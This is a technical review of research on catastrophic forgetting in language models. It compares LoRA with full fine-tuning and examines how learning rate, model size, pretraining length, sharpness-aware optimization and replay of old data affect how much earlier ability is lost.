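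A fair comparison of forgetting requires models that have learned equally well. On the programming questions and answers, LoRA at rank 256 solved 49.8% of HumanEval after four passes, and full fine-tuning solved 49.7% after eight. The LoRA model still averaged 63.1% on the old tests, while the fully tuned one had fallen to 44.6%. After 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, by contrast, the two methods had forgotten about the same amount, but full fine-tuning solved 29.3% of grade-school math problems and LoRA only 20.2%.

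Marek and colleagues found a case where LoRA learned less and forgot more. They pretrained a 205-million-weight model on 30 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of math, making several passes and stopping when the held-out loss began to rise. Their result refutes the idea that a model that learns less must forget less. It is weak evidence against LoRA in general, because they used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for every method, and Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA usually needs a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does.

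The learning rate seems to explain much of the disagreement. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared LoRA and full fine-tuning across a range of learning rates and at several points in each run. When only the rate at which each method learned best was counted, LoRA forgot less, as Biderman and colleagues had found. But across all the rates, for every LoRA version of GPT-2 there was a fully fine-tuned version that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Like LoRA, full fine-tuning at a lower rate learns less and forgets less. The paper found the same advantage for full fine-tuning in Llama 2 7B, but tested that model only on math, where Biderman and colleagues had also found full fine-tuning to be better. Its results therefore don't contradict the large advantage they found for LoRA on code at that size.

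Smaller comparisons point both ways:

- Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA usually forgot less even when both methods did equally well on the new task. With other choices of learning rate and of the factor that scales LoRA's addition, it forgot more.
- *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) found almost no difference in a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model. On the general-knowledge test MMLU the two methods learned equally well, and forgetting was 20.1% with LoRA and 21.4% with full fine-tuning. On medical questions LoRA did slightly worse, at 50.4% against 46.5%.
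- *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five other methods that tune few weights. LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings, but in one of the other three, where its selected learning rate was unusually high, it forgot most.

LoRA tends to give a weight matrix a few strong new directions unlike any in the original. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions and suggest that they explain how such a small addition can do so much damage. Shrinking them after training sharply reduced the pretraining loss and barely affected performance on the new task. Their number grew in proportion to the size of the fine-tuning dataset before leveling off. At very high ranks they disappeared, and LoRA came to resemble full fine-tuning.

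Based on these results, changing the number of tuned weights is a weak and unreliable way to control forgetting, which agrees with the small effect of P in Kalajdzievski's equation.

### Newer equations

More recent equations for later training mostly address neighboring questions. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025), by Liew and Kato, predicts a model's loss from its size N, its first-stage tokens D₁ and its second-stage tokens D₂:

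loss = E + A × D₂^(−α₁) × D₁^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₂) + B × N^(−β)

The α₃ term makes each increase in second-stage data less useful the longer the first stage was. Liew and Kato expect the equation to fail at very large token counts and propose a version in which increasing D₁ beyond a limit has no further effect. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) fits another equation to the same three quantities and reports better extrapolation. These equations describe how a model improves with further training rather than how much it forgets.

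*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) bounds forgetting with a theorem instead of fitting a curve. Under standard assumptions, the forgetting caused by one step is at most a constant times the learning rate times the square root of the loss on the current batch. The bound on each step therefore tightens as the loss on the new text falls, which is consistent with measured forgetting curves tending to slow down. But the sum of these bounds keeps growing as long as the new loss stays above zero, so the theorem doesn't imply a ceiling on total forgetting.

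*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* predicts when a behavior will disappear instead of how much loss will rise. Its authors trained small models on an artificial language with several levels of grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that no longer used some of the rules. The number of steps before a model stopped using a deleted rule grew as

m^(ℓ/2)

where m is the number of alternative rules that remained for each symbol and ℓ is the rule's level, counted from the bottom. With three alternatives left, a rule at the fourth level lasted about five times as long as one at the first. Rules that govern short stretches of text disappeared first, and those that organize the whole sequence disappeared last.

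## Learning rate and the size of each step

The equations from Kalajdzievski and from Bethune and colleagues have no term for the learning rate, but two runs over the same text can forget very different amounts if their learning rates differ. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on examples of software tool use, making two passes over the data with each setting. A run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower on tool use than a run with higher values for both, but 9.27 points higher on a set of abilities the model had before fine-tuning.

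The effect of a token also depends on when it arrives, because the learning rate usually changes during a run. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes a 630-million-parameter model that received a fixed amount of math text during a second stage of 21 billion tokens. The model learned math best from text placed at the end of the stage when the learning rate was constant, but when the rate fell throughout the stage, it learned more from math mixed in earlier, because the final steps were too small to make full use of the text.

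### A law based on summed learning rate

Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, replace the token count with the summed learning rate, S, which is the learning rates of all the later steps added together. They pretrained models of 106 million to 1.7 billion weights on web pages, then switched to Knowledge-Pile, a collection of specialized text. Their equation for the loss on web pages at any point after the switch is

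loss = L₀ + A × (S_pre + S)^(−α) − C₁ × H_pre − C₂ × H + B × (1 − (1 + E × S)^(−β))

The first two terms describe how the loss would have fallen if pretraining had continued. L₀ is the loss floor, S_pre is the learning rate summed over pretraining, and A and α set how fast the loss approaches the floor.

The terms with H_pre and H account for the effect of learning-rate decay before and after the switch. When the rate drops, the weights fluctuate less and the loss falls, but the full reduction takes a few thousand steps. Each drop adds its size to H at the first step, 0.999 times its size at the next, and so on, up to a total of 1,000 times its size. Decaying from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to zero therefore adds at most 0.2 to H. In one of the published fits, C₁ is 0.28, so a full decay at the end of pretraining lowers the loss by up to 0.056.

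The last term, the distribution shift, is the effect of changing the text. It starts at zero and levels off at B as S grows. In the same fit, which also covers replay, B is about 0.27 for training on new text alone, enough to raise perplexity by 30%. E is about 99. The printed equation gives no value for β, so the table uses an assumed value of 0.3 to show the shape of the curve.

| Summed learning rate | Steps at 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Shift in loss if β is 0.3 |
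|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 0.23 |
| No limit | No limit | 0.27 |

Suppose one developer trains for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 and another for 100,000 steps at 0.00001. With batches of 4 million tokens, as in most of these experiments, the first uses 40 billion tokens and the second 400 billion. But S is 1 in both cases, so the predicted shift is the same. The second model's total loss on the old text would be slightly lower, because smaller steps leave less jitter. The gap would be about 0.02 if pretraining had ended at a learning rate of 0.0002, and most of it would close if both developers then decayed the rate to zero.

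Some evidence supports treating steps and step size as interchangeable in this way. Wang and colleagues fitted their constants on some learning-rate schedules and accurately predicted the loss under others, including one in which the rate climbed back to only a tenth of its pretraining peak. But S ignores batch size. The same equation form fitted batches of 1 million and 8 million tokens, though with different shift terms, so values of S are hard to compare when batch sizes differ. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that loss may depend more directly on the effective learning rate than on the nominal one. The effective rate usually means the size of an update relative to the weights it changes.

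The ceiling is better justified here than in Kalajdzievski's equation. Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained on new text for long enough should end up like one that never saw the old text, which would still have a finite loss on that text. They also compared their runs with models trained only on the new text, and the curves were converging. But both curve shapes they tried for the shift term level off, so the fit alone can't establish that a ceiling exists.

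The shift was about the same no matter when the switch happened during pretraining, and nearly the same at 106 million, 594 million and 1.7 billion weights. This seems to conflict with the large advantage Bethune and colleagues found for bigger models, and with evidence that longer pretraining makes models more sensitive. This may be partly because the shift is measured from where continued pretraining would have taken the model, whereas Bethune and colleagues measure the rise from where it started. The compute multiplier also shows that an equal shift undoes a larger share of pretraining in a heavily pretrained model.

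### Three shapes of the old-text loss

After training switches to new text, the loss on the old text may rise steadily, rise and then partly recover, or rise and then fall below its starting value. The shape depends on two opposing effects. The change of text raises the loss, but this effect levels off. Meanwhile, the model keeps learning things from the new text that also help with the old text, such as grammar, and this lowers the loss.

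Wang and colleagues define the critical point as the old-text loss that a model trained only on the new text would eventually reach. After the switch to new text, a model can return to its starting old-text loss with enough training if that loss was above the critical point, but no amount of training is enough if it was below.

The published constants give a rough idea of where the line falls. A is 0.48 and α is 0.51, so, ignoring decay, the remaining benefit of pretraining equals the ceiling on the shift when

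0.48 × S_pre^(−0.51) = 0.27

This gives an S_pre of about 3.2, or 16,000 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. That is 64 billion tokens, about 600 per weight for the 106-million-weight model used in most of the runs. With β again set to 0.3, if a model switched after 5,000 steps, its loss would rise by about 0.12 within the first thousand steps after the switch and return to its starting value after about 10,500, roughly twice the length of its pretraining. If the model switched after 40,000 steps, its loss would never return to its starting value.

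The line also depends on the new text. Switching to legal documents produced a sharper rise than switching to Knowledge-Pile, so fewer models would recover from it. If the constants carried over to larger models, K2-Horizon, which has 7 billion weights and about 3,000 tokens per weight, would be well past the line for text like Knowledge-Pile. Nobody has tested that, and Wang and colleagues caution that their models are much smaller than mainstream ones.

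### Raising the rate after it has decayed

Most developers finish pretraining at a low learning rate, so anyone who continues training has to decide whether to raise it again. Lowering it further with each new dataset limits forgetting, but eventually makes the steps too small for the model to learn much.

Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, studied the effect of raising the learning rate again when training continues on new data. They took Pythia 410M, which had trained on 300 billion tokens of a text collection called the Pile, and trained it further on SlimPajama, a newer collection from similar sources. Jumping straight to the peak rate caused a brief spike in loss, but after 50 billion tokens, how gradually they had raised the rate made little difference. A higher peak rate lowered the loss on SlimPajama but raised it on the Pile.

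They then raised the rate while continuing to train on the Pile itself. The loss on the Pile still rose, even though the text hadn't changed. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, measured the same effect in a 405-million-weight model:

| New peak learning rate | Largest rise in Pile loss, still training on the Pile | Largest rise in Pile loss, training on SlimPajama |
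|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.2 | 0.45 |

At either peak, changing the text added about 0.25 to the rise caused by the higher rate. This subtraction is rough because the largest rises need not have come at the same moment, but it supports Wang and colleagues' choice to add the two effects together. Their equation also gives rises of similar size. Raising the rate makes H negative, which removes the reduction in loss that the equation attributes to decay, and their constants imply rises of roughly 0.08 and 0.16 on unchanged text. The fixed rise in the equation from Bethune and colleagues reflects the same effect.

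Some of this damage may be temporary. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a model moves away from a good solution as the learning rate rises and back toward it as the rate falls. If so, a measurement taken in the middle of a run would overstate lasting forgetting. In the SlimPajama run with a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, the Pile loss fell from 0.35 above its starting value to 0.27 above it by the end of 300 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues describe this kind of partial recovery, although the final decay of the learning rate must account for some of it here.

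Ibrahim and colleagues also tried keeping the learning rate at the low value it had reached by the end of pretraining. This caused the least forgetting, but the model adapted less well to new text than models whose rate was raised and then decayed again. To avoid raising the rate again, they propose holding it constant from one dataset to the next and decaying it only in a copy meant for release. Models trained this way on three successive 100-billion-token portions of SlimPajama showed negligible forgetting. But all three portions contained the same kind of text, so the experiment shows only that this schedule avoids the damage caused by raising the rate.

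### How much a lower rate helps

Learning rates can be compared fairly only if the models learn the same amount. Marek and colleagues pretrained models with 6 million weights on English until they reached a loss of 3.2, then fine-tuned them at different rates until they reached the same loss on Spanish. Lower rates preserved more English, but with diminishing returns. At the low end, cutting the rate tenfold meant training for ten times as many steps and preserved almost no more English.

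Marek and colleagues explain that training at low learning rates approaches a smooth path through the space of possible weights, so halving the rate only doubles the number of steps needed to cover the same path. The learning rate times the number of steps stays constant, and so does the forgetting, as Wang and colleagues' shift term predicts. At high rates, models forget more for the same amount learned. The runs stopped when they reached the target loss and had no planned learning-rate decay, so some of the extra forgetting could come from jitter that a final decay would have removed. Replay made high rates much less harmful.

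A higher learning rate in pretraining has the opposite effect and reduces later forgetting. Marek and colleagues found that models pretrained at a higher rate forgot less during fine-tuning, even though all the models started it with the same English loss. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that 60-million-weight models also balanced learning and forgetting better after pretraining at higher peak rates. Decaying the learning rate over the last 5% of pretraining gave the best balance, while decaying it over the last 20% gave the lowest pretraining loss. Choosing a pretraining schedule only for its final loss may therefore produce a model that forgets more easily.

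Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that, when fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, a moderate cut in the learning rate often sacrifices little performance on the new task. They revisited an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B had forgotten heavily after fine-tuning on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. With a different learning rate and batch size, the model gained more on MMLU than in their rerun of the original setup and lost essentially nothing on older abilities. They point out that researchers usually choose the settings with the best score on the new task, which can sacrifice a lot of retention for a small gain. Results published using this practice may exaggerate how much forgetting a task requires.

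A lower learning rate doesn't always protect a model in a short run. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on reasoning examples and tested it on IFEval, which measures instruction following, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. One pass at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ lowered the IFEval score from 64.2% to 54.3%, while one pass at 1 × 10⁻⁵ lowered it to 40.5%. MMLU-Pro rose from 61.8% to 69.3% at the higher rate but fell to 58.6% at the lower one. A second pass at the lower rate brought MMLU-Pro up to 69.4% but left IFEval at 41.6%. The MMLU-Pro drop probably happened because training stopped before the model had fully adopted a new way of answering. Scores fell more in the run with the smaller summed learning rate, so that sum can't serve as a universal measure of dose for benchmark scores.

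### Letting the loss set the learning rate

Standard schedules start high, when the new text is least familiar, and then decay. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* proposes nearly the reverse, a schedule called FINCH that takes small steps while the loss on the new text is high and larger ones as it falls:

learning rate = base rate / √(recent average loss)

According to the paper's theorem, dividing the learning rate by the square root of the loss keeps the bound on forgetting the same at every step. If the loss falls from 4 to 1, for example, the learning rate doubles. A cap of 5 × 10⁻⁵ stops it from growing without limit.

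In one test, models learned facts about 200 invented authors. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, which started at 53.5% on questions about the authors:

| Schedule | Accuracy on the new facts | Average change on four older tests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.5% | −9.6 points |
| Standard, with a small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 points |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 points |

Across two models and three tasks, the average changes on older tests added up to a loss of 61.9 points with standard fine-tuning and 3.9 with FINCH, a reduction of 93%.

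That figure probably overstates the advantage over a well-chosen fixed schedule, because the paper reports the standard runs that scored best on the new task, a selection rule that Joshi and colleagues criticize. The theorem is also a weaker guide to these experiments than it appears. It assumes plain gradient descent, in which a high loss can produce large gradients and therefore large steps. The experiments used AdamW, which largely cancels this effect by rescaling the gradients.

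The small fixed rate did much worse here than the moderate cuts Joshi and colleagues tried. The task may explain this, since a model can't infer invented facts from its pretraining and has to store each one. Storing them at a low rate takes proportionally more steps, so with too few passes over the data, training ends before the model has learned them.

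## Model size, spare capacity and the length of pretraining

The same later training, at the same learning rate, can barely affect one model and badly damage another, partly because the models differ in number of weights and length of pretraining. The effects of these two properties are easy to confuse. If a model with 1 billion weights and one with 7 billion are both pretrained on 3 trillion tokens, the smaller one gets seven times as much pretraining per weight. If it later forgets more, the cause could be its smaller size or its greater amount of pretraining per weight.

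### When more pretraining makes a worse fine-tuned model

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, by Springer, Goyal and colleagues, tests the effect of pretraining length on OLMo-1B, an open model whose developers released copies saved at many points during pretraining. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned these copies on conversations with an assistant. Before fine-tuning, copies with more pretraining performed steadily better. After fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on ARC. It scored about the same as a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so fine-tuning had canceled the benefit of the second half of pretraining.

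All the checkpoints in this comparison came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had also gone through more of the decay. Decay can itself make a model easier to damage, so, as the paper acknowledges, the OLMo-1B result can't establish that the extra tokens were the cause.

To remove this problem, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15 million to 90 million weights, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text. They decayed the learning rate to zero in every run. Their main model, with 30 million weights, was trained on about 130 to 4,300 tokens per weight.

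They then added random noise to the weights and measured perplexity on ordinary web text. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models with longer pretraining. At first, extra pretraining still lowered perplexity after the noise, because the model improved faster than its sensitivity grew. Past some point, extra pretraining raised it. With more noise, this point came earlier.

Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern, but the noise result is more informative. Models with longer pretraining have less to gain from new text, so the larger rise in their loss after fine-tuning could reflect smaller gains rather than more harm. Models learn nothing from noise, so smaller gains can't explain the noise result.

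A simple case shows how sensitivity can grow. Springer and colleagues analyze a two-layer linear network, which learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength s lowers the loss by s². But noise can now disturb the weights that hold the pattern, which adds at least 2dγ²s to the loss, where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. The loss after noise therefore changes by at least

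(2dγ² − s) × s

Suppose 2dγ² is 0.1. Learning a pattern of strength 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.25 and can add as little as 0.05 under noise, so the pattern is worth learning. Learning a pattern of strength 0.05 lowers the loss by 0.0025 but adds at least 0.005 under noise. Since the network learns weak patterns last, pretraining eventually reaches a point after which every new pattern adds more loss under noise than it removes.

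Developers don't keep the learning rate for fine-tuning fixed, so Springer and colleagues also chose the rate that worked best on each new task. Long enough pretraining still worsened perplexity on web text after fine-tuning for four of six tasks, and performance on the new task for two. On one task, answering questions about social situations, neither got worse. The outcome depends on how quickly the best learning rate falls as pretraining gets longer. If it falls quickly, the smaller steps make up for the model's greater sensitivity, but if it stays the same, performance on both web text and the new task eventually gets worse.

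A developer could also choose a rate below the best one, which can delay the damage but lowers performance on the new task somewhat. The results therefore depend partly on selecting models by their new-task score, which Joshi and colleagues criticize.

In the 7-billion-weight OLMo model, Springer and colleagues saw no such decline with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. That is only about 430 tokens per weight, whereas the decline in the 1-billion-weight model began beyond roughly 2,500. If the turning point depends on tokens per weight, the larger model wouldn't reach it until about 17 trillion tokens. The null result is therefore weak evidence that large models avoid the decline. On the same assumption, the 7-billion-weight K2-Horizon model, at about 3,000 tokens per weight, would already be past the turning point.

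### Running out of room

Pretraining could also make a model easier to damage by using up its storage capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can typically store 2 to 4 bits of information per weight, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model with 6 million weights. Once pretraining has used this capacity, the model can store new information only by displacing old information.

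The first experiment showed the limit of a small model's capacity without any fine-tuning. The model was trained on different mixtures of English and Spanish until it stopped improving, and no mixture gave a low loss on both languages. It was too small to hold enough of both. Forgetting can't explain the result, because the model saw the two languages together.

Marek and colleagues fine-tuned two English models on Spanish. Each had 6 million weights, but one had been pretrained on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000. To discourage forgetting, they penalized changes in the model's predictions on text that the original model had generated. The briefly pretrained model learned Spanish without getting worse at English. With the heavily pretrained model, a strong penalty preserved its English but limited how well it learned Spanish, while a weak penalty let it learn Spanish better but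 allowed its English to get worse.

The heavily pretrained model also started with a much lower English loss, so it had more to forget. Even if it forgot more than the other model, it could still be better at English afterward.

These experiments are good evidence that capacity limits how much very small models can learn without forgetting. They are weaker evidence about models in use, because most of the models tested had no more than 46 million weights, and 17,000 tokens per weight is well above K2-Horizon's roughly 3,000. Marek and colleagues also inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining loss instead of measuring how much information the models had stored.

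Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, study the reverse question of whether early training makes later material harder to learn. In small image classifiers, first memorizing random labels permanently lowered accuracy on the real task that followed. Wider networks lost almost no accuracy. They also reused fewer of the units that had been most active in the first phase, which suggests that they had spare capacity to learn the new task in other units.

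Harwani and Zheng argue that the same thing happens in language models with 100 million to 1 billion weights if the training data grows with the model. Models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended up with a higher English loss than models that started with English. I think this is weak evidence about capacity, because the English-first models saw 2.3 times as much English in total. Also, none of the models processed more than 3 bytes of text per weight, which is less than one ordinary token, so they are unlikely to have run out of capacity.

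### The optimizer changes the trend

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, by Watts, Li and colleagues, shows that two models with the same size and pretraining loss can differ in how easily later training damages them, so capacity alone doesn't explain forgetting.

The idea behind the method is geometric. At the end of pretraining, the average slope of the loss on old text is close to zero, so a small move of the weights does little harm at first. The harm depends on how sharply the loss curves upward as the weights move farther:

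rise in loss ≈ ½ × distance² × curvature

Damage grows with the square of the distance the weights move and in proportion to the curvature. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is designed to find weights where the curvature is low. At each step, it moves the weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favors low-loss solutions where nearby weights also have low loss, but it roughly doubles the computation per step.

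Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 20 million to 150 million weights using either SAM or the standard AdamW optimizer. One comparison used 60-million-weight models pretrained on 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 per weight. After both models were fine-tuned on code to the same loss, pretraining loss had risen by about 0.5 in the AdamW model and 0.1 in the SAM model. SAM's advantage grew with the length of pretraining.

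SAM models often had a slightly higher pretraining loss, so SAM might work merely by slowing pretraining. To test this, Watts and colleagues compared models with equal pretraining loss. On code, music and mathematics data, the AdamW models became more fragile once their pretraining loss fell to around 3.43. The SAM models kept improving over the whole range tested.

Sensitivity therefore depends on more than how many tokens a model has seen and how well it predicts them. However, SAM may only postpone the problem, because curvature in the direction of fine-tuning still increased with more pretraining under SAM, though more slowly. The formula usually overestimated the loss after fine-tuning, and by more after longer pretraining, so it is only a rough guide for heavily pretrained models.

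In a larger, heavily pretrained model, using the SAM optimizer for a short additional stage of training reduced forgetting in most of the fine-tuning tests. Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and trained it on 50 billion more, about 1% as many, using either SAM or the developers' original recipe. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version scored slightly lower on general benchmarks (42.9 against 43.2). It then forgot 31% less than the other version after fine-tuning on one math dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on general instructions, but had no advantage on music data.

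The SAM version also lost 40% less performance when each weight was rounded to 4 bits. Like noise, rounding adds no new information, so this result again suggests a cause other than competition for storage space.

More pretraining with a standard optimizer can make a model of a given size easier to damage with later training. The evidence is strong for models with up to 150 million weights and suggestive at 1 billion. A lack of spare capacity and a sharply curved loss are compatible explanations, since a model that relies on all its weights may have few directions in which they can change without harming performance.

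### Do larger models forget less?

Early evidence that size protects against forgetting came mainly from image classifiers. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) pretrained models on about 14 million images, then taught them to recognize five kinds of object, such as airplanes and cats, followed by five others. While learning the second group, a model with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5 percentage points of accuracy on the first, but one with 86.7 million weights lost less than half a point.

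Larger models forgot less only if they had been pretrained; among models trained from scratch, size made little difference. In the pretrained models, the internal representations of different classes overlapped less as size increased, which may be why learning one class disturbed the others less. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Mehta and colleagues also found that larger models forgot less, and attributed the benefit of pretraining to flatter regions of the loss, which SAM is designed to find.

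Ramasesh and colleagues found no sign that longer pretraining made forgetting worse. They measured how well a model retained the first fine-tuning task, whereas Springer and colleagues measured what it retained from pretraining, so the finding contradicts the results from language models less directly than it seems to.

The benefit of size may also depend on how training proceeds. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) describes earlier work in which longer training eliminated this benefit. The paper's own experiments suggest that the effect of size depends on how much a network's internal features change during training.

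Marek and colleagues compared language models of different sizes that had the same pretraining loss and were fine-tuned to the same loss on new text. The larger models forgot less, both with and without the penalty on changed predictions. But they had also been pretrained on fewer tokens, because a larger model needs fewer to reach a given loss, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from size.

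*A Deafening Silence*, by Han, Song and Park, covers a much wider range of sizes. They trained models from the Pythia family on 40 million tokens of Korean and measured the rise in loss on English text and code. All Pythia models were pretrained on about 300 billion tokens.

| Weights | Pretraining tokens per weight | Korean tokens per weight | Rise in old-text loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 1,900 | 0.25 | 1.45 |
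| 410 million | 730 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| 1.4 billion | 210 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| 6.9 billion | 43 | 0.006 | 0.11 |
| 12 billion | 25 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

Forgetting falls steadily with size, but so do both measures of tokens per weight. Han and colleagues say that the effects of size and the dose of new text can't be separated here, and describe the largest models as "underfed". In longer runs, increasing the Korean text from 40 million to 160 million tokens raised forgetting from 0.24 to 0.31 in the 6.9-billion-weight model and from 0.04 to 0.08 in the 12-billion-weight model.

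A rough calculation suggests that the larger model's smaller dose of Korean tokens per weight doesn't fully explain why it forgot less. To match the 160-million-weight model's 0.25 Korean tokens per weight, the 6.9-billion-weight model would need about 1.7 billion tokens. If its forgetting kept growing at the rate seen in the longer run, it would reach about 0.5, a third of the small model's 1.45 at the same learning rate. However, this estimate extrapolates more than tenfold beyond the data, and the small model had also had over 40 times as much pretraining per weight.

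### The study in which larger models forgot more

Luo, Yang and colleagues found the opposite in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023). They trained BLOOMZ models with 1.1 billion to 7.1 billion weights on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying sentences and composing headlines. Averaged over the five stages, the smallest model lost 9.5% of its original MMLU score, and the loss rose steadily with size to 18.4% for the largest.

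MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%. The smallest model fell from 27.2% to 23.8% and the largest from 33.1% to 25.6%, and all four sizes ended close to chance. The largest model lost more points mainly because it was the only one that started well above chance, as Luo and colleagues suggest.

Their reading-comprehension results are more useful because every model stayed above the 25% expected from guessing. The last column below subtracts that 25% from the scores before and after training.

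| Weights | Score before | Score after | Share of score lost | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 36.8% | 27.3% | 26% | 81% |
| 1.7 billion | 42.7% | 30.1% | 29% | 71% |
| 3 billion | 48.3% | 31.4% | 35% | 73% |
| 7.1 billion | 48.8% | 33.1% | 32% | 66% |

Larger models generally forgot more before the correction, but after it the largest model forgot least and the smallest forgot most. The correction is crude, because a model can score below chance if training gives it a bad answering habit. This seems to have happened to another model in the study, which fell to 20.1% on MMLU. Still, the reversed ranking shows that these results don't establish that forgetting grows with size.

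The training settings may have put the larger models at a further disadvantage. Luo and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for every BLOOMZ model. By the K2 Team's rule for pretraining, the best rate for the 7.1-billion-weight model would be about 40% of the best rate for the 1.1-billion-weight one. Luo and colleagues also never decayed the rate, which may have inflated the measured damage. The smallest models, however, trained on half as many GPUs, which probably meant smaller batches and twice as many steps.

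### Equal training or equal results

Two further results suggest that model size makes no difference. Wang and colleagues' distribution shift hardly changed with size. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that larger models start with better general abilities but have the same trade-off in supervised fine-tuning. At every size tested, high accuracy on science questions came with a substantial loss on earlier benchmarks.

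Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers kept equal across sizes:

| Source | Kept equal across sizes | Effect of larger size |
|---|---|---|
| Ramasesh and colleagues | Accuracy on the new task | Less forgetting |
| Marek and colleagues | Pretraining loss and loss on new text | Less forgetting |
| *A Deafening Silence* | Number of new tokens | Less forgetting |
| Bethune and colleagues | Size of the new dataset | Less forgetting |
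| Wang and colleagues | Summed learning rate | Same shift in loss |
| *RL's Razor* | Accuracy on the new task | Same trade-off |
| Luo and colleagues | New examples and learning rate | More forgetting, before correcting for chance |

Some of these results are compatible. Suppose a given amount of training causes the same shift in large and small models, as Wang and colleagues found. A larger model usually learns more from each step, so it can reach a given loss on the new text sooner and stop with less damage. It would then forget less than a smaller model trained to equal results, but not less than one given equal training. None of these experiments compared the same models both ways, so this remains a hypothesis. It also doesn't explain why *RL's Razor*, which compared models with equal results, found no benefit from size. That may be because it used benchmark scores, which are sensitive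 to answer format.

The best evidence that size itself helps comes from Bethune and colleagues. Their models all had about the same amount of pretraining per weight, so the larger ones did not benefit from having a greater share of their capacity unused. The larger models did get less new text per weight, but this doesn't fully explain their advantage, because in the fitted law forgetting falls faster with size than it rises with the amount of new text. For training on arXiv papers, the law predicts that a model ten times as large, given ten times as much new text, would have about a third of the rise in loss, not counting the fixed increase from restarting training.

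A developer who increases model size and pretraining together can expect some protection against forgetting, at least up to the 1.27 billion weights that Bethune and colleagues tested. If the developer instead keeps the model small and extends its pretraining, the same later training may do more damage, even though doubling pretraining halves the ratio of later to earlier training.

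## How a small share of old data changes the outcome

Most of the runs described so far used only new text in later training. Replay adds some pretraining text, and even a small share can reduce forgetting as much as a large cut in new data would.

### A second term in the objective

If a share p of the training tokens comes from pretraining text, training minimizes

loss = (1 − p) × loss on new text + p × loss on old text

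If the old text includes Python, a weight change that makes the model worse at Python now raises the training loss. The old-text term has little effect at first, because the average slope of the old-text loss is close to zero at the end of pretraining. As the model forgets, that slope gets steeper and pulls the weights back harder. This may be why a small share p of old text can be enough.

### What 1% of old text does

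Bethune and colleagues mixed different amounts of pretraining data, from 0 to 5%, into the fine-tuning data. With no replay, the pretraining loss rose throughout fine-tuning, but 1% nearly stopped the rise. With replay, the models learned the new text about as well as without it, although they needed more steps. When new text was scarce, a little replay improved their performance on it by reducing overfitting.

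In the fitted law, replay multiplies the number of weights by

1 + B × p

For arXiv papers, B is 544, so with 1% replay the model forgets as if it had 1 + 544 × 0.01 = 6.44 times as many weights. Since α is 0.74 here, the part of the loss rise that depends on model size shrinks by a factor of 6.44^0.74, or about 4. The fixed rise from restarting training stays the same.

B ranges from about 260 for legal opinions to about 9,100 for math exercises. The table gives the law's predictions for the 41-million-weight model after fine-tuning on 30 million tokens.

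| Later text | B | 1% replay divides the size-dependent part by | Total rise without replay | Total rise with 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 287 | 2.0 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Web pages (OpenWebText2) | 1,544 | 2.4 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Books (PG-19) | 368 | 3.5 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| arXiv papers | 544 | 4.0 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Math exercises (DM Mathematics) | 9,135 | 28 | 1.8 | 0.12 |

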